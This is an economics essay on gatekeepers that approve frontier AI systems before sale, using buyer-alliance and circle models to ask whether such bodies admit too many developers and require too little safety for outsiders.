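# Gatekeepers that approve frontier AI systems before sale: effects on market entry and safety spending

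## What a gatekeeper decides, and what would count as too many developers or too little safety

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and only a handful of companies build them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent one of those companies, Anthropic, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use two of its models, Mythos and Fable. According to public reports cited in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, another US company had warned officials that researchers knew how to get around the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. It could not screen out foreign users that fast,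 so it switched both models off for everybody. Two weeks later a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos but did not change the requirement for Fable.

The Commerce Department was acting as a gatekeeper, a body whose approval a developer needs, by law or in practice, before it can sell to some or all buyers. Several proposals would make such approval a permanent condition of selling frontier AI. Would the gatekeeper tend to admit too many developers or too few, and would it demand too much safety or too little? The best-known economic model of buyers who band together, which Che and Gale published in 1997, predicts too many firms and too much quality, so the idea that a gatekeeper would demand too little safety needs to be tested, not assumed.

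### Four kinds of gatekeeper

A licensing body is a public authority that can forbid development or release until a developer meets its conditions. It answers to the legislature that created it and to the courts that review its decisions. Licensing can start long before sale. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how separate licences might work. The owner of a data centre would need one before anybody trained a frontier model there, and the developer would need a second to train the model and a third to put it on the market. Smith wants requirements at every stage partly because a body that licensed only the last stage would act too late if a rival state stole the model from a badly secured cluster during training.

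An authorised private evaluator is a private organisation that the state recognises to assess developers. It answers to both the state, which can withdraw recognition, and the developer, which usually pays its fee. It can refuse to issue a certificate, but the law determines whether a developer can sell without one. The United States has a weaker version of this arrangement. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, such an auditor may find fault but cannot stop a sale.

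A buyer alliance is a group of buyers that selects suppliers through one agent, the sponsor. The sponsor sets the alliance's rules and decides which suppliers may compete for the members' business. It answers to the members and can withhold only their business, so a developer it rejects can still sell to everyone else. A single large buyer has a similar power, and Anthropic's dealings with the US government give some idea of its limits. Early in 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the restrictions Anthropic had placed on military use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports, from the company's stock-market prospectus, that revenue for the first half of the year was still about 14 times what it was a year earlier. Nobody knows what revenue would have been without the dispute, but the designation plainly did not shut Anthropic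 out of the market.

The last kind of gatekeeper is a government that blocks releases informally. The law sets out no settled approval procedure, but developers expect trouble if they release a model without the government's consent. It is hard to say whom this gatekeeper answers to. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision to block Mythos and Fable as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the government's own technical evaluators had little say. It is equally unclear what the gatekeeper can refuse. Two people told CNBC, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use new models, while a White House official told the same reporters that the administration gives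 no approvals. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system.

### Format, number and standard

Every gatekeeper has to choose how to control the market. It can prescreen, which means examining and selecting suppliers or products before buyers choose among them, or it can let every developer compete under common rules and act against those that break them. American states have so far taken the second approach. *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new requirements by Tam, lists a California law in force since January 2026 that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent compliance audits in Illinois from 2028. This approach can still include strong enforcement powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim,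 Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's newest proposals include emergency shutdowns. Managed competition combines the two approaches. A sponsor selects the suppliers and sets the rules, and members then choose among those suppliers.

The gatekeeper also determines, deliberately or not, how many developers enter the market. A sponsor can announce that it will sign contracts with three developers. A licensing body would more likely publish conditions and admit every developer that meets them, so the number would depend on the cost of meeting them.

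That ties the number of developers to the gatekeeper's remaining choice, the safety standard, which is the level of safety it requires for approval. Safety spending is what a developer puts into testing, safeguards, security and safety research, whether in money, staff, computing power or delay. A developer may spend more than the standard requires, and it may also spend a great deal on paperwork that prevents no harm. A gatekeeper can therefore raise spending, which is easier to measure than safety, without making systems safer.

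### The yardstick

"Too many" and "too little" need a measure. The usual one in economics is total surplus, which adds up the gains of buyers and firms. For frontier AI the sum also has to include external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers. With n developers and a safety standard s,

W(n, s) = V(n, s) − n × [F + K(s)] − H(n, s)

where V is what the systems are worth to their buyers, less the cost of serving them, F is what each developer spends to build its system, K(s) is what each spends to meet the standard, and H is the expected external harm (each possible harm multiplied by its probability). Prices do not appear, because what a buyer pays a developer receives. There is excess entry when n exceeds the number that makes W largest. The standard is too low when another dollar of safety spending would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm.

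Whether a market has too many developers depends heavily on whose gains are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer spends 10 before its first sale and causes expected external harm of 4. One developer creates value for buyers of 60, two together create 80, three create 92 and four create 99. Prices fall as more developers compete, and the value divides as follows.

| Developers admitted | Buyers' gain after paying | Developers' profit | External harm | Total surplus |
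|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 38 | 4 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 8 | 52 |
| 3 | 44 | 18 | 12 | 50 |
| 4 | 55 | 4 | 16 | 43 |

A sponsor that counts only its members' gains wants four developers. If it also counts the developers' profits, the best number is three, which gives a total of 62 (44 in members' gains plus 18 in profits), compared with 60 for two developers and 59 for four. If it counts harm to outsiders as well, the best number is two. The third developer adds 12 of value and costs 10 to set up, so it is worth admitting only if it adds less than 2 of external harm. The fourth would still want to enter, since each of the four would earn a profit of 1, but it would add only 7 of value at a cost of 10. Much of its revenue would come from customers who would otherwise have bought from the other three.

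Whether a gatekeeper should require a safeguard also depends on whose welfare it counts. A safeguard might cost each developer 1, cut the external harm each causes from 4 to 2, and do nothing for customers. With two developers, it would raise total surplus from 52 to 54, so a gatekeeper that counts everyone's welfare should require it. A sponsor that counts only buyers' welfare would gain nothing from it, and would lose if developers passed the cost on in their prices.

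The assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of developers is a simplification. The fifth developer adds less harm than the first if one stolen model could do as much damage as five, and more if competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. A government's verdict also depends on whether it counts losses to foreigners. This matters for measures like the June directive, which cut off foreign users in particular.

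### What it costs to be one more developer

The result in the example depends on the 10 that each developer spends before it sells anything. This is a fixed cost, which does not grow with the number of customers, and every entrant spends it on repeating work that others have already done. If developers had only the cost of serving customers, an extra developer would duplicate nothing, and external harm would be the only argument against a crowded market.

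Fixed costs in frontier AI are very large. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's internal use of its own models, while serving customers cost $2.38 billion. Not all of the $5.93 billion is a cost of entry, since some pays for staff to use Claude in their daily work and some for models that do not exist yet. Still, Anthropic's results fit an industry with high fixed costs. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year.

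In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the cost of a single frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The lower figures in public debate often cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Anthropic's figure for half of 2026 exceeds OpenAI's for all of 2024.

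A latecomer may not have to repeat all of this. Much of the leader's spending goes to finding out what works, and a follower can learn that from publications, from rumour or from the leader's own model. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over roughly a year. A follower that skips the exploration would be expected to devote a larger share of its spending to final runs. MiniMax did (about 23%, against 10% at OpenAI), but Z.ai's share was only 12%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If followers do get by on a fraction of the cost, an extra developer behind the frontier wastes less than the table suggests, but the saving does not extend to an extra developer at the frontier.

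Part of the cost of safety is fixed as well. Before release, a developer has to test a model for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and secure its data centres, however many customers it later gets. The cost of monitoring how people use the model grows with use. It is hard to learn from developers' accounts how much they spend on either. Safety has no separate line among the three main costs that Tom's Hardware takes from Anthropic's prospectus, which are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing.

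The timing of the spending also affects who will enter. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025, Hindustan Times reports, and it owes many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer has to weigh the risk of a later refusal before it signs such contracts, so a gatekeeper can reduce entry even if it never refuses anyone.

Few companies develop frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* also counts five major American developers, but with Microsoft instead of Meta, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the American total at five to ten. By these counts, a gatekeeper that turns away one developer removes between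 a tenth and a fifth of the American field.

### Safety for customers and safety for outsiders

Customer-facing safety work improves the product for the buyer. A bank that buys an AI system, for example, wants reliable answers and wants its data to stay private, and it will switch to another developer if it gets neither. Outsider-facing safety work mainly protects people who have no part in the sale. It includes safeguards that deny users help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and controls that keep a system from escaping human direction. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, classed the worst of these dangers as "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

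A customer can see a safeguard that protects outsiders as a defect. The ability to find software flaws alarmed the Commerce Department, but a security company would want to buy it. Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies for that kind of security work.

Many safety measures protect both customers and outsiders. The six companies that agreed to hire auditors also promised a timetable for technical controls to keep their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls protect customers whose files the model handles and strangers whose systems it might break into. Buyers will pay for their own protection, so developers provide some of these controls without being required to, though probably less than outsiders would want.

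### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper can err by approving a dangerous system or by refusing a safe one. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, L the loss from approving it if it is dangerous, and G the gain that society forgoes by refusing it if it is safe. Approval is worthwhile when (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L, which means when p is below G / (G + L). If L is 99 times G, the gatekeeper should approve only systems with less than a 1% chance of being dangerous, and it will then refuse a great many safe ones. Raising the pass mark on a given test reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. Only a better test reduces both, and Smith judged in 2024 that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy.

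The June directive is hard to classify under this scheme. If the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards gave ordinary users a serious weapon, Anthropic had in effect wrongly approved its own product, and the government corrected the mistake. If the weakness was minor, the government refused a safe product and harmed customers such as Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada and has gone to court to overturn the directive.

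Smith sees the same two dangers in the design of a whole licensing regime. Loopholes and incompetent enforcement leave threats unaddressed, while overbroad restrictions could entrench a few powerful companies. But these two errors don't correspond exactly to too little safety and too few developers. A gatekeeper that judged every system correctly, and approved only those whose benefits to buyers exceed their expected harm, could still end up with too many developers, because each new one repeats the fixed costs of the last.

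## Why a buyers' agent may admit too many firms

In the invented market described earlier, a sponsor that counted only its members' gains wanted four developers, although two would have produced the largest total surplus. Economists took a close interest in such sponsors in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration tried to rebuild American health insurance around them. The design was called managed competition, and its best-known advocate was Alain Enthoven of Stanford University.

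### The sponsor's job

Enthoven (1993), in *The History and Principles of Managed Competition*, explained why people who buy health insurance individually get a bad deal. Insurers charge each customer according to expected medical costs, so the sick face premiums they cannot pay. Healthy people put off buying until they fall ill. Selling to individuals is expensive (Enthoven put administrative costs at 40% of medical claims or more), and insurers make contracts complicated partly so that customers cannot compare prices. His remedy was a sponsor, such as an employer, public agency or purchasing cooperative, that contracts with several health plans. Each plan combines insurance with a network of doctors and hospitals, and each member chooses one plan a year.

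Much of the sponsor's work is stopping plans from making money without offering better value. Plans must accept everyone who chooses them and charge the same premium whatever a member's health. Members enrol through the sponsor, so plans can't discourage sick applicants. The sponsor also contributes no more than the price of the cheapest plan. If that plan costs $300 a month and another costs $340, a member who wants the second pays the whole $40 difference. If the sponsor instead paid 80% of either premium, the difference would shrink to $8, and the cheaper plan's lower price would attract few members. The sponsor also moves money from plans with unusually healthy members to plans with unusually sick ones. In one large experiment, the most expensive 1% of patients accounted for 28% of a year's spending, so a plan could otherwise do very well just by avoiding them.

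The sponsor also decides which plans may compete. Enthoven wanted regional cooperatives for small employers to use "business judgment in determining the numbers and identities of competitors". Some reformers wanted to require cooperatives to offer every federally certified plan. Enthoven thought cooperatives should favour competition by default but be able to refuse plans that might go bankrupt, attracted hardly any members, or would not cooperate in sharing the cost of sick patients. He also worried about many insurers offering much the same doctors, which raises administrative costs and weakens the sponsor's bargaining position. He gave no formula for how many plans would be too many. The health programme for California's public employees, which he cited as a success, offered 28 plans to more than 870,000 people.

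### What a sponsor does with its discretion

Che and Gale (1997), in *Buyer Alliances and Managed Competition*, studied how a sponsor chooses the format of competition, the number of firms that may compete and the quality of care. In their theoretical analysis, the sponsor is biased toward prescreening firms, admits too many of them and requires too much quality, compared with the optimum.

Steven Salop's 1979 circle model, which Che and Gale cite, illustrates roughly how large the error in the number of firms can be. The derivation and numbers below are not theirs.

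Suppose buyers are spread evenly around a circle one mile long, where each buyer's position represents their taste. Around the circle are n equally spaced firms, each offering a slightly different product. A buyer at distance x from a firm values its product at tx less than a perfect match. Every buyer buys exactly one unit, and the total number of buyers is set to 1. Each firm spends F before it sells anything, and all firms have the same cost of serving each customer. Let p be the amount by which a firm's price exceeds that serving cost.

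Suppose a firm charges p and its neighbours charge q. The buyer who is indifferent between the firm and a neighbour sits at the distance x where

p + tx = q + t(1/n − x)

The firm sells to every buyer within distance x on either side, so its sales are 2x = (q − p + t/n)/t. Its profit is p times those sales, less F, which is highest when 2p = q + t/n. Since all the firms are alike, p and q must be equal, which gives p = t/n. More firms mean closer rivals and lower prices. Each firm serves 1/n of the buyers and earns t/n² − F.

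The most distant buyer is 1/(2n) from a firm and the average buyer 1/(4n), so poor matches cost buyers t/(4n) in total. Adding what they pay above serving cost, buyers lose

t/n + t/(4n) = 5t/(4n)

This loss shrinks with every firm that enters. A sponsor that cares only about buyers therefore admits firms until they can only just cover their costs, which happens when t/n² = F, or n = √(t/F). A planner who counts everyone's gains ignores the price and minimises the cost of poor matches plus the cost of setting up firms, t/(4n) + nF. The planner therefore admits half as many firms, n = ½√(t/F).

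With t = 100 and F = 1, the sponsor admits ten firms and the planner five. Going from five to ten reduces buyers' losses from 25 to 12.5 but cuts the firms' combined profit from 15 to zero, so total surplus falls by 2.5. The tenth firm takes in 1 above its serving costs, just enough to cover its entry cost, but it improves the match between buyers and products by only 0.28.

*The Circle Model*, a short textbook treatment, attributes the excess of firms to prices that don't reflect the value of another firm. That value depends on how far the average buyer is from a product, but firms set prices for the buyer at the edge of their territory, who is the one likely to leave. Those prices are high enough to pay for too many firms.

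Enthoven's sponsor can also require every plan to cover the same services. If that cuts t from 100 to 25, open entry supports five firms instead of ten and buyers' losses halve, to 6.25. The efficient number of firms also halves, so the sponsor still admits twice as many as it should. Standardisation is a clear gain only if the old differences mostly served to make prices hard to compare. Making products alike hurts buyers who want different things.

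The factor of two also depends on everyone buying one unit at any price. Gu and Wenzel (2009), in *Product Variety, Price Elasticity of Demand and Fixed Cost in Spatial Models*, let buyers purchase less when prices rise, and found that the number of firms can then be too high, too low or about right. In their model, an extra firm lowers the price and people buy more, a benefit the basic circle model leaves out. Robert Barro, also working with a circular market, found that free entry produces roughly the best number of firms, though buyers consume too little. In such a market, a sponsor that admits every viable firm ends up with roughly the right number. For AI systems sold by the amount of use, it seems more realistic to assume that purchases vary with price than that each buyer takes one unit, so the factor of two deserves little weight as a forecast.

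### Too much quality, and compared with what

Suppose the sponsor also sets a quality standard s. Buyers value the standard at s, and meeting it costs each firm K(s), however many customers the firm has. A firm breaks even when t/n² = F + K(s), so a higher standard means fewer firms.

How high the sponsor sets the standard depends on how much of the cost its members bear. Suppose the standard rises enough to cost the existing firms one more dollar in total. Some firms leave and stop spending their fixed costs, so buyers' payments rise by only 50 cents. With fewer firms, matches get worse, which costs buyers another 12.5 cents. Buyers therefore bear 62.5 cents of each extra dollar of quality spending, and the sponsor keeps raising the standard until the last dollar buys only 62.5 cents' worth of quality. This means nK′(s) = 8/5, where n is the number of firms and K′(s) is each firm's marginal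 cost of quality. For a fixed number of firms, efficiency would require nK′(s) = 1.

Let K(s) = 0.02s², and keep t = 100 and F = 1. The table compares gains under three arrangements, measured relative to an ideal in which every buyer gets a perfectly matched product of the lowest quality at serving cost. Most of the figures are therefore negative.

| Who decides | Firms | Quality | Buyers | Firms' profit | Total |
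|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quality, anyone may enter | 9.4 | 2.7 | −10.7 | 0 | −10.7 |
| Sponsor chooses both for buyers | 8.2 | 4.9 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| Planner chooses both for everyone | 3.5 | 7.1 | −28.3 | 21.2 | −7.1 |

With 8.2 firms in the market, the sponsor demands a quality standard of 4.85, which is above the efficient level of about 3.0. But a planner who could choose both the standard and the number of firms would want much higher quality from far fewer firms. Each firm has to pay for quality separately, so a given standard costs less in total with three or four firms than with eight. Rounding to whole firms changes little. The sponsor would admit eight firms and set a standard of 5.3, and the planner would admit four and set 6.25.

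A market described as having "too much quality" can therefore have products that are worse than they should be. Higher total spending on quality doesn't necessarily mean better products either. The sponsor's 8.2 firms spend a total of 3.9 on quality, while the planner's firms spend only 3.5 and reach a much higher standard. The same reasoning applies when a gatekeeper sets a standard for safety work that customers value and each developer must do for itself, such as making answers reliable.

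If the law stopped the sponsor from capping the number of firms, the high standard of 4.85 would be best even for a planner, because it discourages some of the wasteful entry. Firms make zero profit under open entry, so whatever is best for buyers is also best overall.

### Why prescreen?

Prescreening was common when Che and Gale wrote. Schlesinger (1997), in *Countervailing Agency*, reported that many employers prescreened health plans and so restricted their workers' choice. He also wrote that members might want help because plans publicize their good features but not their drawbacks, and some forbid doctors to tell patients about those drawbacks. A sponsor with expert advisers can find out things that a member comparing brochures cannot.

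The table suggests another motive for prescreening, which is to raise quality. When firms choose their own quality, each weighs the cost against the customers it would win, and they settle on a standard of 2.7. Admitting only firms that meet a standard of 4.85 makes the sponsor's members better off by about 0.4. Total welfare rises by the same amount, so this is a reason to prescreen but not evidence of a bias toward prescreening. There is a bias only when members gain from screening while total welfare falls.

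A sponsor may instead admit too few firms when it uses screening to make firms compete for all its members at once. Take the circle with t = 100 and two firms that have already spent their fixed costs. Each charges 50 above serving cost, and poor matches cost buyers another 12.5, so buyers lose 62.5. If the sponsor commits to buying everything from one of the two, each firm will cut its price to serving cost rather than lose all its customers. Members then lose only what poor matches cost, which doubles to 25. They are 37.5 better off, but the firms are 50 worse off, so total surplus falls by 12.5. A sponsor that counts only its members' gains will still choose the exclusive contract.

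This is one possible source of the bias and should not be attributed to Che and Gale. It also fits poorly with their finding of too many firms, because the sponsor in the example ends up with one firm.

### Sponsors that can make firms bid

The circle model with open entry assumes that the sponsor can lower prices only by admitting another competitor. A sponsor that could collect fees or fix prices in advance would not need so many firms. Suppose it admits five firms, charges each an admission fee of 3 and gives the money to its members. The firms still break even. Members lose 25 through prices and poor matches but receive 15, for a net loss of 10, compared with 12.5 under open entry. Because the members now receive all the profit, the sponsor takes it into account and chooses the efficient number of firms. On this view, Che and Gale's result on the number of firms matters most for sponsors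 that cannot collect fees or fix prices in advance.

Exclusive contracts are a cruder tool, and in an industry with very high fixed costs they may well lead a buyers' agent to admit too few firms. If firms bid before they spend their fixed cost, F, the winner has to recover it from the members, who then lose 25 + F. Under open entry they lose 12.5√F. The exclusive contract is better for members whenever fixed costs are so high that open entry would support only two or three firms. At F = 11.1, for example, open entry supports three firms and members lose 41.7, compared with 36.1 under an exclusive contract. Two firms would be best for everyone together, with a combined cost of matches and entry of 34.7. Whether frontier AI is such an industry depends on how much buyers care about the differences between systems as well as on the cost of building one.

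*Group purchasing, nonlinear tariffs, and oligopoly* (Marvel and Yang, 2008) surveys earlier work in which buyers who promise to buy from a single seller get a lower price but an inefficient mix of products. In one of those models, by Dana, the price falls to the seller's marginal cost. Marvel and Yang add that a group can get much of the benefit without exclusivity if each seller offers discounts based on its share of the group's purchases. A firm selling to individuals competes only for those who are close to switching, because a price cut for them is also a price cut for everyone else. A discount tied to the group's total purchases makes sellers compete for every member.

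Buyers who form a group may gain nothing if they cannot commit to buying from one seller. *On the unprofitability of buyer groups when sellers compete* (2019) studies this case for buyers who operate in separate markets. If each extra unit costs a seller no more than the last, forming a group has no effect. If each extra unit costs more, the group leaves its members worse off, provided the sellers settle on the outcome that is best for the sellers.

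Exclusivity can also hurt buyers. Chen and Li (2013), in *Group Buying Commitment and Sellers' Competitive Advantages*, modelled two firms selling to a group whose members have different tastes. Committing to one seller helps members when the products are of similar quality, but it may hurt them when one product is much better, or when the products differ little in the features on which tastes vary. The two-firm circle helps show why. If one product is worth d more than the other to every buyer, its maker can win an exclusive contract while charging d above serving cost, and so keep the whole advantage. When members choose individually, it raises its price by only a third of d, because it also wants customers whose tastes lean toward the rival. With t = 100, committing leaves members worse off than choosing individually once d exceeds about 70.

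Chen and Li also found that group buying can raise or lower investment in quality, depending on how similar the two sellers' investment costs are. Marvel and Yang found that share-based discounts raise a seller's return on making its product better than a rival's. Inderst and Wey found that large buyers can strengthen a supplier's incentive to cut its costs. These results do not support a general rule that buyer alliances produce too much quality. In Che and Gale's model the sponsor chooses the quality of care, whereas in these later models the sellers decide how much to invest.

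Firms may be able to bargain too. A bigger alliance does not always get better terms. Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power*, give a reason why buyers in separate markets can gain by negotiating together, but Inderst and Montez (2019) found that a larger buyer pays a higher price per unit when buyers are weak negotiators, because size makes each side depend more on the other. The ability to switch suppliers may matter more than size. Marvel and Yang note that large pharmacy chains, which cannot shift their purchases between suppliers, do not get the discounts that hospital purchasing groups get. Caprice and Rey study this kind of leverage among retailers that decide together which suppliers to drop. An alliance would have little such leverage over two or three developers that each offer something its members cannot do without.

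Che and Gale's concern about the number of firms applies most strongly to an alliance whose market share is large enough to keep a firm in business. In the circle model, the sponsor's decision determines whether a firm exists at all. But an alliance that buys a twentieth of an industry's output mostly chooses among firms that have already spent their fixed costs, so admitting one more wastes little beyond the cost of another contract.

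### Disloyal sponsors and hidden quality

The analysis so far assumes that the sponsor serves its members. Marvel and Yang report that the main competitive worry about hospital purchasing groups is that they might instead take fees from established suppliers in return for shutting out rivals. The circle model shows how strong that temptation could be. With t = 100 and F = 1, four firms earn 5.25 each. A fifth firm would cut that to 3, so the four would together pay up to 9 to keep it out, while the newcomer could offer no more than the 3 it hopes to earn. A sponsor that sells its decisions to the highest bidder will therefore exclude the fifth firm, even though it would improve matches by 1.25 at a cost of 1, and the market will have too few firms.

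Enthoven saw a related danger in sponsors that offer a product of their own. He wanted the sponsor to be an impartial broker, and complained that the agency running Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, protected its traditional programme from competing plans.

The other half of the result does not hold when nobody can observe quality. A firm wins no customers by spending money on a feature that neither the sponsor nor the members can see, so price competition will push such spending toward zero. Quality is then too low, even though the sponsor would gladly have demanded more. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) studies buyers who cannot observe quality, or prove it in court, when they sign a contract. The best procedure in that setting can be an auction that accepts bids only within certain ranges. A floor on bids, for instance, would stop a seller from winning simply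 because its product is bad and therefore cheap to make. Inviting fewer bidders may also help when firms can cut corners after signing, since fierce competition produces low bids, which leave little money for doing the job well.

*Regulation of Duopoly* (Wolinsky, 1997) studies a regulator that can control prices and restrict quantities but cannot control quality. It compares managed competition between two firms with splitting the market into two regulated monopolies. If the regulator knows the firms' technologies, the monopolies can reach the best possible outcome, while managed competition distorts quality. If it does not, neither arrangement is ideal, but the monopolies still tend to choose better quality, and competition tends to leave firms less excess profit.

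That trade-off matters for a buyers' agent, who gives no weight to profit and so wants to reduce it. An earlier version, *Regulation of Duopoly Under Asymmetric Information* (Wolinsky 1993), found that regulating prices tends to beat assigning local monopolies when the regulator gives high priority to reducing profits, provided the firms know each other's costs when they choose quality. A sponsor that counts only buyers would therefore probably choose competition in some cases where a planner would prefer monopolies and better products. But splitting the market requires the regulator to set prices for firms that face no rival, and Enthoven doubted that American regulators could do this well. He observed that those who set hospital rates were unwilling to let inefficient hospitals close.

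Schlesinger's objection to managed competition went further than any of these. He argued that even a well-run sponsor that gives members exactly what they want would neglect society's interests wherever they differ from those of individual patients. The circle model cannot represent this objection because it includes only buyers and firms.

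## What changes when the harm falls on outsiders

One extra term brings Schlesinger's objection about society's interests into the circle model. Suppose each developer that enters causes expected external harm of h. The planner now minimises t/(4n) + n(F + h), so the efficient number of developers falls from ½√(t/F) to

n = ½√(t/(F + h))

The sponsor's choice does not change. It still admits √(t/F) developers, because h appears neither in its members' losses nor in the developers' accounts.

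With t = 100, F = 1 and h = 5.25, the efficient number of developers is two, but the sponsor admits ten. Poor matches, entry costs and external harm add up to 65 with ten developers and 25 with two. Admitting too many developers therefore adds 40 to the total, compared with 2.5 when there was no external harm.

Making developers pay for the harm would solve only part of the problem. If each had to pay h in damages or tax, developers would enter until they broke even at t/n² = F + h, which gives four entrants. That is still twice the efficient number, because each entrant would still get some of its revenue from customers taken from its rivals.

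If total harm were the same however many developers entered, the efficient number would return to five.

### A safeguard the sponsor would refuse

Suppose a safeguard costs each developer 3 and prevents all 5.25 of the harm that developer would otherwise cause. Each developer then has to spend 4 before it sells anything, so open entry supports five developers instead of ten. Buyers' losses double, from 12.5 to 25, because prices rise and matches get worse. Outsiders avoid 52.5 of harm. The net gain is 40, but a sponsor that counts only its members' gains and losses will not require the safeguard.

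The sponsor would refuse a cheaper safeguard too. Members still bear 62.5 cents of each extra dollar that developers spend on meeting a standard, but they get nothing in return when the money protects only outsiders. The sponsor's preferred amount of such spending is therefore zero, even though it demanded more quality than developers would have chosen for themselves. Its total safety spending could look impressive and still include nothing for outsiders.

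The result is slightly weaker because members are also part of the public. With these numbers, the sponsor would require the safeguard if its members made up more than about a quarter of the people at risk. A group of hospitals or banks would fall far short of that share, but a national government buying on behalf of its citizens might reach it, at least for harm done at home.

### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

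Many people use AI through a company that has built a product on someone else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses who pays for safety in that case. One provider sells access to a language model to m competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty, and the provider bears none of it.

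The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee. The firms choose how much safety training to add, and then how much to produce. The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and they pay a higher fee for it.

Let x be the amount of training data the provider collects for safety (Tsoy's n) and k the amount a firm adds. Each unit the firm produces costs it

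c = a + b/(k + x^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the extra cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly data reduces it. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with a particular firm's task than the firm's own data. A firm adds data until the next item costs as much as it saves, which gives

k = max(0, k_m − x^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

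Each item of data costs λ, and A is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises. Each firm therefore adds enough training to the provider's to reach a target, k_m, and adds none if the provider's training already exceeds that target.

Competition affects the target through A:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

M is the size of the market, q is each firm's sales per consumer, and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A firm that cuts its costs counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain, even though the industry as a whole has gained nothing. If the firms and the provider maximised their joint profit, they would replace A with 2Mq/(2 + γ(m − 1)), which is always smaller. To maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare (consumers' gains plus all profits), they would replace A with (3 + γ(m − 1))Mq/(2 + γ(m − 1)).

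The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical market with γ = 0.8 and β = 1. The target that two competing firms would choose is set at 100, and the provider's own training is assumed to fall short of every target shown.

| Firms | Target under competition | Best for joint profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

Tsoy finds that downstream competition generally raises safety investment above the level that would maximise joint profit. Adding firms still lowers each firm's safety target, because a firm with fewer sales gains less from cutting its unit cost. With m competing firms, investment exceeds the market-welfare level only when γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. Two firms can never meet that condition, and five meet it only if γ is above about 0.59.

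The provider is more likely to do too little. Bargaining gives it only a fraction φ of what its training is worth to the firms. If it charges a subscription and the firms are still topping up, it chooses

x_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is what the provider pays for an item of data. The best amount for the whole industry is the same expression without φ. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider collects a quarter as much data as it should. All the firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone. Charging by the token (the small unit of text in which developers meter use) makes the shortfall worse. When the provider does so much training that the firms stop adding their own, a second formula applies:

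x_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

The provider chooses the smaller of x_s and x_b, though never less than a baseline of 1.

Market welfare leaves out harm that nobody in the market pays for. In an appendix, Tsoy adds such harm to consumers, and since consumers in the model do not change their purchases in response, the same algebra works for harm to outsiders. The welfare benchmark becomes

A_mw + Mq × b_c/b − Mq × a_c/(1 − a − w)

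where A_mw is the market-welfare value of A given above, w is the cost of running the model, and b_c and a_c are the unpaid harm per unit of output that training can and cannot reduce. The last term is negative because safer models lower firms' costs and so raise sales, and every extra sale brings some harm that training cannot prevent. Suppose there is no harm of that kind. The five firms in the table then go from investing too much to investing too little once b_c exceeds 22% of b, the corresponding cost that the firms bear themselves. For ten firms the figure is 41%. A moderate amount of external harm is enough to reverse the verdict on competition.

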